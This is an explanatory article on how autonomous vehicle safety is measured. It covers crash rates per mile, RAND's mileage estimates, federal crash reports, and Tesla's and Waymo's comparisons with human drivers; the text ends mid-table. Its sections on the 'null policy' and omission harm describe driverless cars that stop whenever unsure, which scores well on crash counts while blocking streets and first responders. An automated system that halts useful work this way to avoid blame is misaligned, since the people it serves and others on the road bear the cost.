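# Mileage, disengagements and overcautious stopping in autonomous vehicle safety statistics

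## What the statistics count, and why a parked car scores well

Regulators, companies and researchers use autonomous vehicle safety statistics to judge how safely cars drive themselves on public roads. Most of these statistics count crashes, or crashes per mile driven. Some count the times a human took over from the software. Companies publish such figures when they want to expand, and regulators collect them as a condition of a permit. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits and can restrict them. In November 2026 it banned Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from driving its cars on state freeways (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

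Crash counts cover only some of the ways a car can harm other people. They leave out, for example, a driverless car that stops in front of a fire engine without hitting anyone.

### The driving system, its human helpers and the fallback stop

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, without a human watching the road, within stated conditions such as an area on a map, a range of speeds or a kind of weather. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that California's rules cite, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). SAE reserves the term ADS for Levels 3 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2 the car may steer or brake, but a person has to watch the road the whole time. The 2021 revision named these levels "Driver Support Systems", according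 to Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation*.

Crash statistics for a supervised driver-assistance system reflect the human driver and the software together. If the system goes 10,000 miles without a crash, the driver may have prevented several. A driverless car has nobody on board to make up for the software's mistakes.

Companies test an ADS with a safety driver before they run it without one. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the text of the state's new rules, describes a safety driver as someone who sits in the driver's seat, monitors the road and the system, and stands ready to take over immediately. A disengagement occurs when the safety driver takes over or the system switches itself off.

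When a driverless car encounters a situation it cannot manage, a remote assistant gives it information or advice and can set it a new goal, but does not steer or brake. The DMV treats remote driving, which means steering or braking the car from a distance in real time, as a separate job.

When an autonomous car cannot continue its trip, it comes to a minimal risk condition, which the DMV currently defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. How the car stops depends on its location and the fault. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a vocabulary entry from the British standards body, describes a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault pulling onto the hard shoulder, and a slow city shuttle with a damaged lidar (a laser range sensor) stopping where it is. SAE requires this ability at Level 4, the level at which a car needs no human to fall back on. According to the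 SAE passage reproduced in CCAM Taxonomy's *Dynamic driving task fallback*, a system that reaches a minimal risk condition in only some of the cases that demand one does not qualify as Level 4. Every Level 4 car is therefore designed to stop when it needs to. But the DMV's definition refers only to the risk of a crash, so a car stopped in a live traffic lane with a queue behind it can meet the definition.

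### Counts, exposure and rates

Exposure is the amount of driving during which a crash could have happened, usually measured in miles. A crash rate is the number of crashes of a given kind divided by exposure, normally expressed per million miles.

Suppose Fleet A has 10 crashes in 1 million miles and Fleet B has 5 crashes in 100,000 miles. B's crash rate is five times A's, at 50 per million miles compared with 10, even though its lower count makes it look twice as safe. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If both fleets had the same underlying rate, B would have about a 1 percent chance of having five or more of the 15 crashes, since it drove only one-eleventh of the total miles.

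Crashes per mile is a fair comparison only if the miles are alike. A company can accumulate miles on empty roads, where no other traffic tests the software. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calls this "low value" driving. The crashes must also be counted by the same definition. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles*, which covers the company's first million miles with no human driver in the car, lists 20 contacts. One was with a plastic sign stand that the wind blew against a car, a kind of contact that human drivers seldom report. Only two of the 20 met the criteria of a federal crash database. The rate per million miles is therefore 20 or 2, depending on the definition, and the human benchmark (the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads) has to use the same definition as the company.

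### Why rare events need so many miles

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, but they are very rare per mile. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles a driverless fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the 2013 rate.

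The calculation is short. Write p for the chance of a death in any one mile, so p = 1.09 / 100,000,000. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers gets through one mile without a death with probability 1 − p, and through n miles with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a very small p this is almost exactly e^(−pn). To claim 95 percent confidence, the fleet needs a clean run so long that a merely human-level fleet would achieve it at most 5 percent of the time:

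e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and n ≈ 3 / p ≈ 275 million miles.

The fleet has to cover the distance in which human drivers would on average have caused three deaths, without causing any. Kalra and Paddock express this as C = 1 − Rⁿ, where C is the confidence, R the chance of a mile without a failure, and n the number of miles. The same rule applies to more common events. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the fleet needs 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, and at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, it needs 1.6 million without a reported crash.

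A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that ten thousand cars would take six weeks. The evidence about deaths is therefore available only after a company has put a large fleet on the road, which is a problem for a regulator who wants it beforehand.

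The 275 million miles is a best case because it assumes no deaths. If the fleet instead kills people at a rate 20 percent below the human one, Kalra and Paddock estimate that it would take about 5 billion miles to show the difference, and even then the test would miss a real improvement half the time. Reducing the chance of a miss to one in five takes 11 billion miles. The distance grows as the fleet's death rate gets closer to the human rate, reaching 215 billion miles for a 5 percent improvement. The human benchmark also changes over time, and in 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

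The blog Driverless Future argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people, but this raises the estimate only slightly, from 275 million miles to 291 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper from SAE, criticizes RAND and others for using the Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This criticism does not affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact formula above. It has some merit for the larger figures, but a fleet 20 percent better than human drivers would have had about 43 deaths in 5 billion miles, and Kalra and Paddock treat the approximation as sound above 30.

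Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, then at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, argue that the count of miles has to start again after even a one-line change to the planning software, because nobody can know whether the change has introduced a new failure. Taken strictly, this is too severe. A small fix to one manoeuvre surely leaves most of the old evidence relevant, though nobody can tell from mileage alone how much.

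The test mileage California requires looks small compared with these numbers. Before a company may apply to deploy light vehicles commercially, it must complete at least 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). At the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, an average driver would finish 50,000 miles without a reported crash about nine times in ten, so a test phase without one is weak evidence about a system's crash rate. The DMV also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

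### The null policy

A car that never leaves its parking space follows the null policy, which is to do nothing. Over a year it causes no crashes, so it ties for first place on a bare count and has a perfect rate of zero per car or per hour. Its rate per mile is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. RAND's formula handles this case sensibly, since the confidence C is 0 when n = 0, and a parked car's record provides no evidence about its driving.

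Dividing crashes by miles keeps a parked car out of the ranking, but it doesn't exclude a car that drives and stops whenever its software is unsure. Nor does the rate measure whether a car is useful. If a fleet covers 1 million miles with 2 crashes and stops in traffic 1,000 times, for twenty minutes each, its cars spend 333 hours standing in the road. Those hours add no miles and, unless somebody runs into one of the cars, no crashes, so the published rate is 2 per million miles whether the stops last twenty minutes or two hours. If each stop also replaces a manoeuvre that carried some small risk of a collision, stopping more often improves the rate.

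A stationary car can still be in a crash. More than half of the contacts in Waymo's first million rider-only miles involved a human driver hitting a stationary Waymo car. Some of those cars had stopped for good reason, including one that was waiting to pick up a rider. A crash count includes a badly placed stop only if someone hits the car, and it never includes the delay to other road users.

### A safety rule that must leave room to drive

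The Mobileye paper proposed a way to judge driving without relying on mileage. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, turns the legal duty of care into mathematical rules about distance, right of way and braking. A car that follows them should never cause a crash, though others may still hit it. The model does not require that a car never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on a busy highway can do nothing to guarantee that. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that forbidding such situations "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

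"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" sets three requirements for driving rules. The rules must be sound, meaning that they match how people understand the law and that nobody would crash if everyone obeyed them. A car's compliance must be efficient to verify. The rules must also be useful, meaning that they permit agile driving, because an overly defensive car confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. For example, a rule that let a car change lanes only when no other driver had to adjust would not be useful, because in most cities the car would wait a very long time for a large enough gap.

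The conflict between soundness and usefulness shows up in the formula for a safe following distance. For two cars at the same speed v, the gap d that the rear car must keep is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − v² / 2B.

Here ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its maximum acceleration before it responds, b is the minimum braking it then applies, and B is the hardest braking it assumes of the car in front. With the invented but plausible values ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the gap at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour) is about 29 metres. A larger B covers more emergencies but requires a longer gap. If B is infinite, meaning the car in front might stop instantly, the last term disappears, the gap grows to 54 metres, and the rear car treats all traffic ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set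 these values, because the choice depends on how much caution a society wants on its roads and the proof works for any of them.

However, this usefulness requirement applies to the rules, not to individual cars. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates the model in a formal logic of duties, interprets it as requiring cars to avoid aggressive driving and as permitting, but not requiring, them to drive assertively. One of the model's rules does require a car to act when it can avoid a crash without causing another. Otherwise, a car that stays parked all day, or remains stopped in a lane long after the way has cleared, breaks no rule about following distance.

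### Harm by acting and harm by not acting

The car stopped in the lane may still hurt someone. Omission harm is harm that results from a system not acting, as when a stationary car blocks the street and an ambulance arrives late. It differs from the harm a car does by acting, as when it runs a light or swerves into a cyclist. Cautious driving can cause either kind. A car that brakes hard for a shadow and is hit from behind has done harm by acting. A single stop can cause both, since the braking is an act and the twenty minutes of standing still afterwards are an omission.

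Omission harm is also harder to count. A crash has a time, a place and physical damage. Measuring a delay requires estimating what would have happened had the car moved on, and how much harm the difference caused. Human drivers also block streets, but there is no benchmark for that comparable to the one for deaths.

The California Public Utilities Commission did not order companies to report details of cases where cars "have stopped and are not moving when they should be" until 2024. Its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) acknowledged that neither of the state's passenger programmes had required this information. By October 2026, California also had a rule that penalises companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*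 (2026).

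## Crash counts without comparable miles: federal reports and Tesla's figures

The only national database of self-driving car crashes in the United States contains no mileage. It consists of reports required by the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in June 2021 to find defects that might require a recall. The order names the companies that must report, including carmakers, suppliers of driving software and robotaxi operators. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

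### Which crashes companies must report

The order applies to cars with an ADS and to cars with Level 2 driver assistance, which a driver must supervise. A crash is reportable only if the system was engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. This window matters because automation can switch off just before an impact. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), NHTSA found that the driving system had shut down no more than 2.5 seconds before the crash. Under a rule that counted only systems engaged at the moment of impact, this would have been classed as a crash without automation.

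A crash is reportable even if the car touched nothing, as long as its braking or steering contributed to a collision between others. A robotaxi that blocks the road without contributing to a collision generates no report.

The order then sets a severity threshold, which is much lower for an ADS than for Level 2:

| Outcome of the crash | Car with an ADS | Car with Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
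| Death, hospital transport, airbag deployment, or a struck pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
| Only property damage, $1,000 or less | Monthly report if the car was the only vehicle involved or struck something | No report |

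NHTSA added the $1,000 threshold in 2025. Until then, ADS companies had to report crashes with far less damage, so a fall in the counts after June 2025 would not by itself mean the cars had improved. For minor crashes, reporting now also depends on which vehicle hits the other. If a driver bumps a stationary robotaxi and does $500 of damage, the operator no longer has to report it, but it still does if the robotaxi bumps a parked car.

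### Why the counts mostly rank fleets

Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. NHTSA warns on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that the crash counts are therefore not adjusted for exposure.

The California State Assembly's paper gives 1,352 reported ADS crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas. Nearly all of the cars operate in those three states, so the totals partly reflect where the cars are and don't show that robotaxis drive worst in California.

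A ranking of companies has the same flaw, and the reporting thresholds add another. Waymo's reports include crashes that only dent a bumper, while a Level 2 manufacturer's reports cover more serious crashes, such as those that deploy an airbag. Even among Level 2 manufacturers, the counts depend on how a company learns of a crash. Some cars transmit the data automatically within moments. Other manufacturers hear about a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. NHTSA notes that a company may report more crashes simply because its telemetry is good, so a manufacturer could improve its ranking by collecting less data.

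### The IIHS repair

In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, describes how it tried to turn the federal reports into a crash rate. Its researchers took the ADS reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed hundreds of duplicates, as well as incidents in which the automation was not engaged, the car was not on a public road or no real crash took place. That left 736 crashes.

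Most of these were too minor to compare with human crash records, which come from the police. Human drivers do not call the police when they scrape the underside of the car on a parking lot ramp, but a robotaxi company had to report that. The researchers judged, case by case, whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. An airbag deployment always made a crash reportable, but a complaint of pain did not if the person then left the scene. By this standard, only 22 percent of the crashes were likely to be police-reportable: 89 involving Waymo, 50 Cruise (General Motors' former robotaxi company), 10 Zoox and 10 other companies.

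Waymo had the most crashes in those figures, but it was also the only company that published its driverless mileage, so it is the only one whose crash rate can be calculated. Of its 89 crashes, 64 happened in driverless operation over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Zoox did not publish its mileage, so its 10 crashes can't be compared with that rate. Zoox's rate would be the same as Waymo's if its cars had driven 7.8 million miles, and about four times as high if they had driven 2 million.

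IIHS compared Waymo's rate with that of human drivers in the same places over the same period, who drove about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. Human drivers would have had about 200 such crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

This is good evidence, within limits. Sixty-four crashes are enough to rule out luck as the explanation, since the 95 percent range for Waymo's true rate is about 1.0 to 1.6 crashes per million miles, against a human rate of about 4. The researchers used judgement to sort the crashes, but they would have had to discard about 136 driverless Waymo crashes by mistake to erase the gap, out of the 577 they discarded for all companies. Some errors would work against Waymo. Around half of all human crashes go unreported, and a robotaxi's exposed sensors make even a light knock expensive. If the researchers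 kept some crashes that human drivers would have settled privately, Waymo's real advantage is larger than 68 percent.

Waymo's rate relative to human drivers varied widely by city. It was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent below in Los Angeles and only 35 percent below in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 percent above. The study covers too few miles to compare deaths, since at the 2013 national rate human drivers would have caused about half a death in 50 million miles. IIHS's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer "on a limited scale" and said that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Even after extensive work cleaning the data, the researchers had a rate only for Waymo, because it chose to publish its miles.

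### Tesla's miles per crash

Since 2018, Tesla has regularly reported the average distance its cars travel between crashes. It sells two Level 2 systems, Autopilot, which drivers have used mostly on freeways, and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also drives on city streets. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla claimed one crash per 6.36 million miles on Autopilot, against a national average of one per 702,000 miles, a ratio of about nine to one, as Hareyan reported for the website Torque News.

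Tesla's figures include mileage, but they compare different kinds of roads, cars and drivers. Autopilot miles are mostly freeway miles, and freeways have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. The average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety features that a new Tesla has. Tesla owners are more likely than other drivers to be in late middle age. Tesla also defines a crash differently, counting one when an airbag or a similar restraint deploys.

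The figure also depends on the drivers, who prevent some of the software's crashes. Suppose that FSD on its own would crash every 53,000 miles and that drivers prevent 99 of every 100 of those crashes. The published figure would be 5.3 million miles per crash. It would be the same if the software were ten times better, crashing every 530,000 miles, and drivers prevented 9 of every 10 crashes. The published rate therefore does not show how often the software would crash with nobody in the driver's seat.

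In *Article 39*, the evidence it assembled for exemptions from European driver-assistance rules, Tesla itself lists the driver's ability to take over among the causes of its low collision rates. That is a reasonable way to describe a supervised product, but it means the rates don't predict how the same software would perform in a robotaxi.

### Goodall's adjustment for roads and age

Disputes over the mileage behind Tesla's crash rates predate the federal order. NHTSA once credited Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, with a 40 percent cut in crash rates, measured as airbag deployments per mile. Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims* recounts that NHTSA had backed away from the figure by May 2018, and that a researcher, Whitfield, later obtained the underlying data and showed how weak it was.

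*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) is the most careful attempt to correct Tesla's own figures. It covers the reports from July 2018 to March 2021 and compares Teslas on Autopilot with Teslas driven without it but with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, switched on. In Tesla's figures, the Autopilot group's crash rate was 43 percent lower on average.

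Tesla did not publish the road types, so Goodall took them from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that had recorded 323,384 miles of driving in 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. In that study, 93 percent of Autopilot miles and 30 percent of other miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 miles per hour or more, which he treated as freeways. He took the difference in crash risk from a second study, which had filmed about 3,500 American drivers in their own cars. When he weighted those drivers to match the ages of licensed drivers nationally, their crash rate per mile was 2.01 times as high off freeways as on them.

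The adjustment asks what Autopilot's crash rate would be on an ordinary mix of roads. Let f be its rate on freeways, so that its rate elsewhere is 2.01f. In the first quarter of 2021, Tesla reported the equivalent of 23.9 Autopilot crashes per 100 million miles, hence

0.93f + 0.07 × 2.01f = 23.9, so f ≈ 22.32.

In the study of American drivers, 28 percent of miles were on freeways. On that mix the Autopilot rate becomes

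0.28 × 22.32 + 0.72 × 2.01 × 22.32 ≈ 38.6.

The rate for the other Teslas hardly changed, from 48.8 to 49.5, because their mix of roads was already close to the national one. Autopilot's advantage in that quarter fell from 51 percent to 22 percent. Over all eleven quarters, the average advantage fell from 43 percent to 10 percent, and in two quarters of 2019 the adjusted rate was worse with Autopilot than without it.

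Goodall also adjusted for age, using a survey of 424 Tesla owners, nearly half of whom were between 55 and 74. The adjustment raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11 percent. He did not compare Tesla with the national average, because Tesla's definition of a crash was too unclear.

Goodall established that road type alone could account for most of the gap that Tesla had advertised, but the 10 percent figure is not a measurement of Autopilot's benefit. It depends on 28 cars, many of them driven around Boston in early 2018, and it assumes that the two-to-one ratio between road types holds for Teslas. The adjustment also leaves out differences within a road type. Drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a freeway, which are risky maneuvers.

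In January 2023 Tesla revised its past reports, saying it had found double-counted crashes, faulty mileage records and events in which no restraint had deployed. It also merged its two groups of manually driven cars, those with and without active safety features. Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, compared the old and new figures. Autopilot's crash rates changed by an average of 3.6 percent, but the rates for manual driving changed far more. For the first quarter of 2021, the old reports gave 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles with active safety features and 102.2 without them. The merged rate was 101.6, which is about what the old figures would give if almost nobody drove with the features on.

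That is hard to believe, because automatic emergency braking is on by default at the start of every drive in a Tesla, and an earlier survey of cars from various manufacturers found that 93 percent of such systems were switched on. Goodall considered several explanations, including unusual classification rules and missing data, but could not confirm any. The revision changed Autopilot's apparent advantage that quarter from about twice as safe as manual driving with active safety features to almost five times as safe as manual driving of any kind.

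### The 2025 method and the replies to it

In November 2025 Tesla published a new page for FSD that improved on the old one by giving actual counts, separating highways from other roads and restoring the two groups of manually driven Teslas. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) gives the North American totals as 715 major collisions over more than 3.6 billion miles, or one per 5.1 million miles, compared with one per 699,000 for the average American driver. Tesla rounded this to "7x fewer". By 2026, according to the news site Electrek, the page gave one per 5.3 million miles for FSD and one per 660,000 for the average driver.

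FSD's eightfold advantage over the average driver includes an advantage that manually driven Teslas already have. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives one major collision per 2.2 million miles for manually driven Teslas with active safety features and one per 855,000 miles for those without them. The Teslas with these features travel 3.3 times as far between major collisions as the average driver, and Teslas using FSD travel 2.4 times as far as that. Only the 2.4-fold difference can be credited to FSD, and part of it may come from where and when people use the system.

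Even the first factor is uncertain, because the national average is an estimate Tesla made from two federal sources. Tesla divided all the miles driven in the country by the number of vehicles in crashes from which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. Many cars are towed after crashes in which their airbags didn't deploy, so this method counts more human crashes than Tesla's own definition would. In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained to NHTSA about the mismatch. In their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they cited a Reuters investigation and noted that federal data on airbag deployments were available. Tesla also estimated the split between highways and other roads in the "U.S. average" by applying the proportions from its own manually driven cars.

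Tesla acknowledges that its method has limits, some of which may bias the comparison against its cars. For example, many human drivers' crashes go unreported to police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. Tesla correctly argues that the comparison within its own fleet is the most direct one.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who writes on the safety of automated vehicles, calculates in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025) that on highways FSD travels 8.9 million miles per major collision, against 5 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. He doubts even that advantage of 1.8 to one. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active within the last five seconds, whereas the federal window is 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from a bad manoeuvre and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla doesn't count the crash against FSD and presumably counts it as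 manual driving. The worst crashes can also destroy the equipment that transmits the data, and Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received none.

His objection about easy miles is probably the most damaging. Tesla's 6.4 billion FSD miles, spread over about 2.9 million equipped cars in the United States, come to roughly 2,200 miles per car. Owners evidently use the system for a small part of their driving, and they choose which part. Some report that FSD switches off in sun glare, which leaves the human to drive a stretch that is dangerous for anybody. Selection can also make FSD miles riskier, as in the accounts Koopman mentions of drunk drivers relying on the system to get home.

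He concludes that the 2025 page reveals nothing useful about FSD's safety, and that a fair test might or might not find the system more dangerous on than off. This seems right for the sevenfold claim. Tesla's evidence for Europe addresses one of his complaints by comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, separately for each class of road. FSD's rate of major collisions was 69 percent lower on arterial roads, 50 percent lower on urban collector roads and 40 percent lower on local streets. These differences are substantial but much smaller than seven to one, and they are hard to explain by road type. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty, and that the results are associations rather than proof of cause.

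The European figures have the same strength and weakness. Between 10 April and 26 July 2026, customers in five countries drove 26.0 million highway miles on FSD without a collision, while Tesla's manually driven cars with active safety features had 88 collisions in 266.8 million miles, according to EVWire (2026). At the manual rate, the FSD cars would have had eight or nine collisions, and the probability of none would be about 1 in 5,000. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but customers may have preferred to use FSD on quiet roads in good weather. Tesla's tests with its own engineers are much weaker evidence. They covered 793,000 miles in eight European countries with no collision that Tesla attributes to FSD, but by Tesla's own estimate, an average American driver would have about a 30 percent chance of covering that distance without a major collision.

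### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla also runs a robotaxi service, which started in Austin, Texas, in 2025. Its crashes fall under the stricter federal ADS rules if Tesla reports the system as an ADS. The public files show how many crashes Tesla reported, along with the month, the type of road and the kind of object hit, but they do not include the miles driven, which are needed to calculate how often the cars crash.

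Rallies' *Tesla’s FSD Logs 8.2B Miles with 7x Fewer Collisions*, a short summary for investors and so a weak source, gives 14 crashes since mid-2025, five of them in January 2026. Any crash rate depends on a guess about distance. If the fleet had driven 500,000 miles, 14 crashes would be 28 per million, and if it had driven 2 million, they would be 7 per million. Comparing either rate with the human benchmark requires removing the minor crashes. IIHS found that 22 percent of other companies' crashes were police-reportable, and if that share applied here, about three of the 14 would count. That gives 6 per million miles on the shorter distance and 1.5 on the longer, and IIHS's human rate of about 4 lies between them. The 22 percent is probably too low, since it comes from years when companies had to report smaller scrapes. With only three crashes, chance alone could also make these rates much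 too high or too low.

Outsiders would struggle to sort the crashes properly. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for three items in a report: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. NHTSA withholds these items until its chief counsel rules on the claim. Senator Markey's office and Koopman both describe Tesla as the only company that routinely makes such redactions. The written account would often show whether a robotaxi drove into a pole or was hit by another driver at a red light.

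California closed part of the gap in April 2026, when it began requiring companies with testing or deployment permits to report their total miles and to submit crash reports in the federal format even if the federal order lapses. These rules do not apply to a fleet in Austin. The two senators want NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage, fleet size, unplanned stops and interference with emergency vehicles. According to their letter, NHTSA uses the order to detect defects early and did not design it to compare companies. In May 2026 the agency asked the White House budget office to approve another three years of data collection, as it announced in the Federal Register (NHTSA, 2026).

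## Waymo's crash rates against human drivers

Waymo publishes the number of miles its driverless cars travel, a figure that is missing for Tesla's robotaxis. Its Safety Impact Hub, a web page with downloadable data, compares those cars' crashes with the crashes an average human driver would have over the same distance in the same cities. The newest release, from 24 September 2026, covers 271.3 million rider-only miles up to the end of June in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. According to Waymo, its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, and 82 percent fewer involving any injury.

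### Which crashes Waymo counts

Waymo's comparison starts with the reports it files under NHTSA's Standing General Order. In 41 percent of its collisions with other vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Nobody knows how often human drivers have collisions that minor, so Waymo concentrates on three outcomes that police records capture better: any reported injury, an airbag deployment in any vehicle, and a serious injury or death. It classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars, regardless of fault.

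Waymo requests the police report and uses the officer's grading to decide whether an injury was serious, because the human figures also come from police gradings. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car and crashes in which its car was in a valid parking space, since police records do not count such vehicles for human drivers either.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Reduction |
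|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The counts in this table follow from the reductions Waymo publishes. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes, a reduction of 82.12 percent, so the expected number is 841 / 0.8212 ≈ 1,024 and the actual number is 1,024 − 841 = 183.

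### How the human benchmark works

Waymo's researchers count crashed passenger vehicles, rather than crashes, in state police records and divide by the miles that people drive in the counties where the robotaxis operate, leaving out freeways. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company records a crash whenever one of its own cars is involved, so the fair comparison is with 3.3. A fleet that crashed exactly as often as human drivers would look almost 1.8 times as bad if it were compared with 1.9.

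The researchers then correct for injury crashes that are never reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent go unreported, so the recorded number is divided by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by about 47 percent. Waymo applies this correction only to the any-injury outcome, not to airbag deployments or serious injuries. It thinks human drivers' crashes in those two categories probably also go unreported more often than its own, so those comparisons may be slightly unfair to Waymo.

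A further adjustment deals with location. Robotaxis go where riders want to go, which is mostly the dense parts of a city, and human drivers crash more often there. Waymo divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and calculates

B = Σ wᵢ × (cᵢ / mᵢ),

where B is the benchmark, wᵢ the share of Waymo's miles driven in cell i, cᵢ the number of human-driven vehicles that crash there, and mᵢ the miles people drive there. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their overall rate is 3. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving downtown, its benchmark is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5. When Waymo (2025) described the change in its release notes, using data up to July 2024, the weighting had raised the injury benchmark from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles, or by 29 percent, and the airbag benchmark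 by 18 percent.

Both adjustments are reasonable, but both make Waymo look better. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the injury benchmark in the newest release would fall from 3.77 to about 2.57, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82 to 74 percent. Without the location weighting, the advantage would be 77 percent, assuming the weighting still adds 29 percent to the benchmark. Without either adjustment, Waymo would still have 66 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

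Waymo's announcement goes further than this supports. It states that "at least 841 people" avoided injuries, reasoning that each avoided crash would have hurt at least one person. But 841 is an estimate of avoided crashes, not a minimum, and it includes a correction for crashes that police didn't record. Without that correction, it would be about 514. Waymo notes that the 32 percent is a national figure that may not fit its cities, and that it has no confidence interval for it.

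The comparison does not correct for some differences between Waymo's driving and human driving. Human drivers crash more often late at night, for example, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the traffic data are annual averages.

### Three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58

The figure of 95 percent fewer serious crashes is based on very few crashes. Waymo gives the unrounded reduction as 94.82 percent and the difference as 55 crashes over 271.3 million miles. This implies that human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes over that distance (55 / 0.9482 ≈ 58), while Waymo had 3. Waymo's rate is 0.011 per million miles, and the human rate is 0.214.

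Waymo's figures for individual cities lead to the same counts. They imply that Waymo had one serious crash in Phoenix, where human drivers would have had nine or ten, and two in San Francisco, where human drivers would have had about 33. Waymo had none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 10, 4 and 2 respectively. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the crashes expected of human drivers but 30 percent of the miles. The 100 percent reduction that Waymo lists for Atlanta means little, because a fleet that crashed at the human rate would have had no serious crashes there about 15 percent of the time.

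The count of three is so small that chance could easily have made it one or six. To allow for this, Waymo uses the exact Poisson method, which gives the range of true averages that could plausibly have produced the count. If the true average were 0.62 crashes, three or more would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were 8.77, three or fewer would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval therefore runs from 0.62 to 8.77 crashes, or from 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles. If the 58 is exact, Waymo's true reduction lies between 85 and 99 percent. Waymo announced the result as "20x fewer", but the data fit anything from about 7 to 94 times fewer.

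The percentage has risen from release to release without any change in the count:

| Data up to | Rider-only miles | Reduction | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170 million | 92% | 38 | 3 |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 94% | 50 | 3 |
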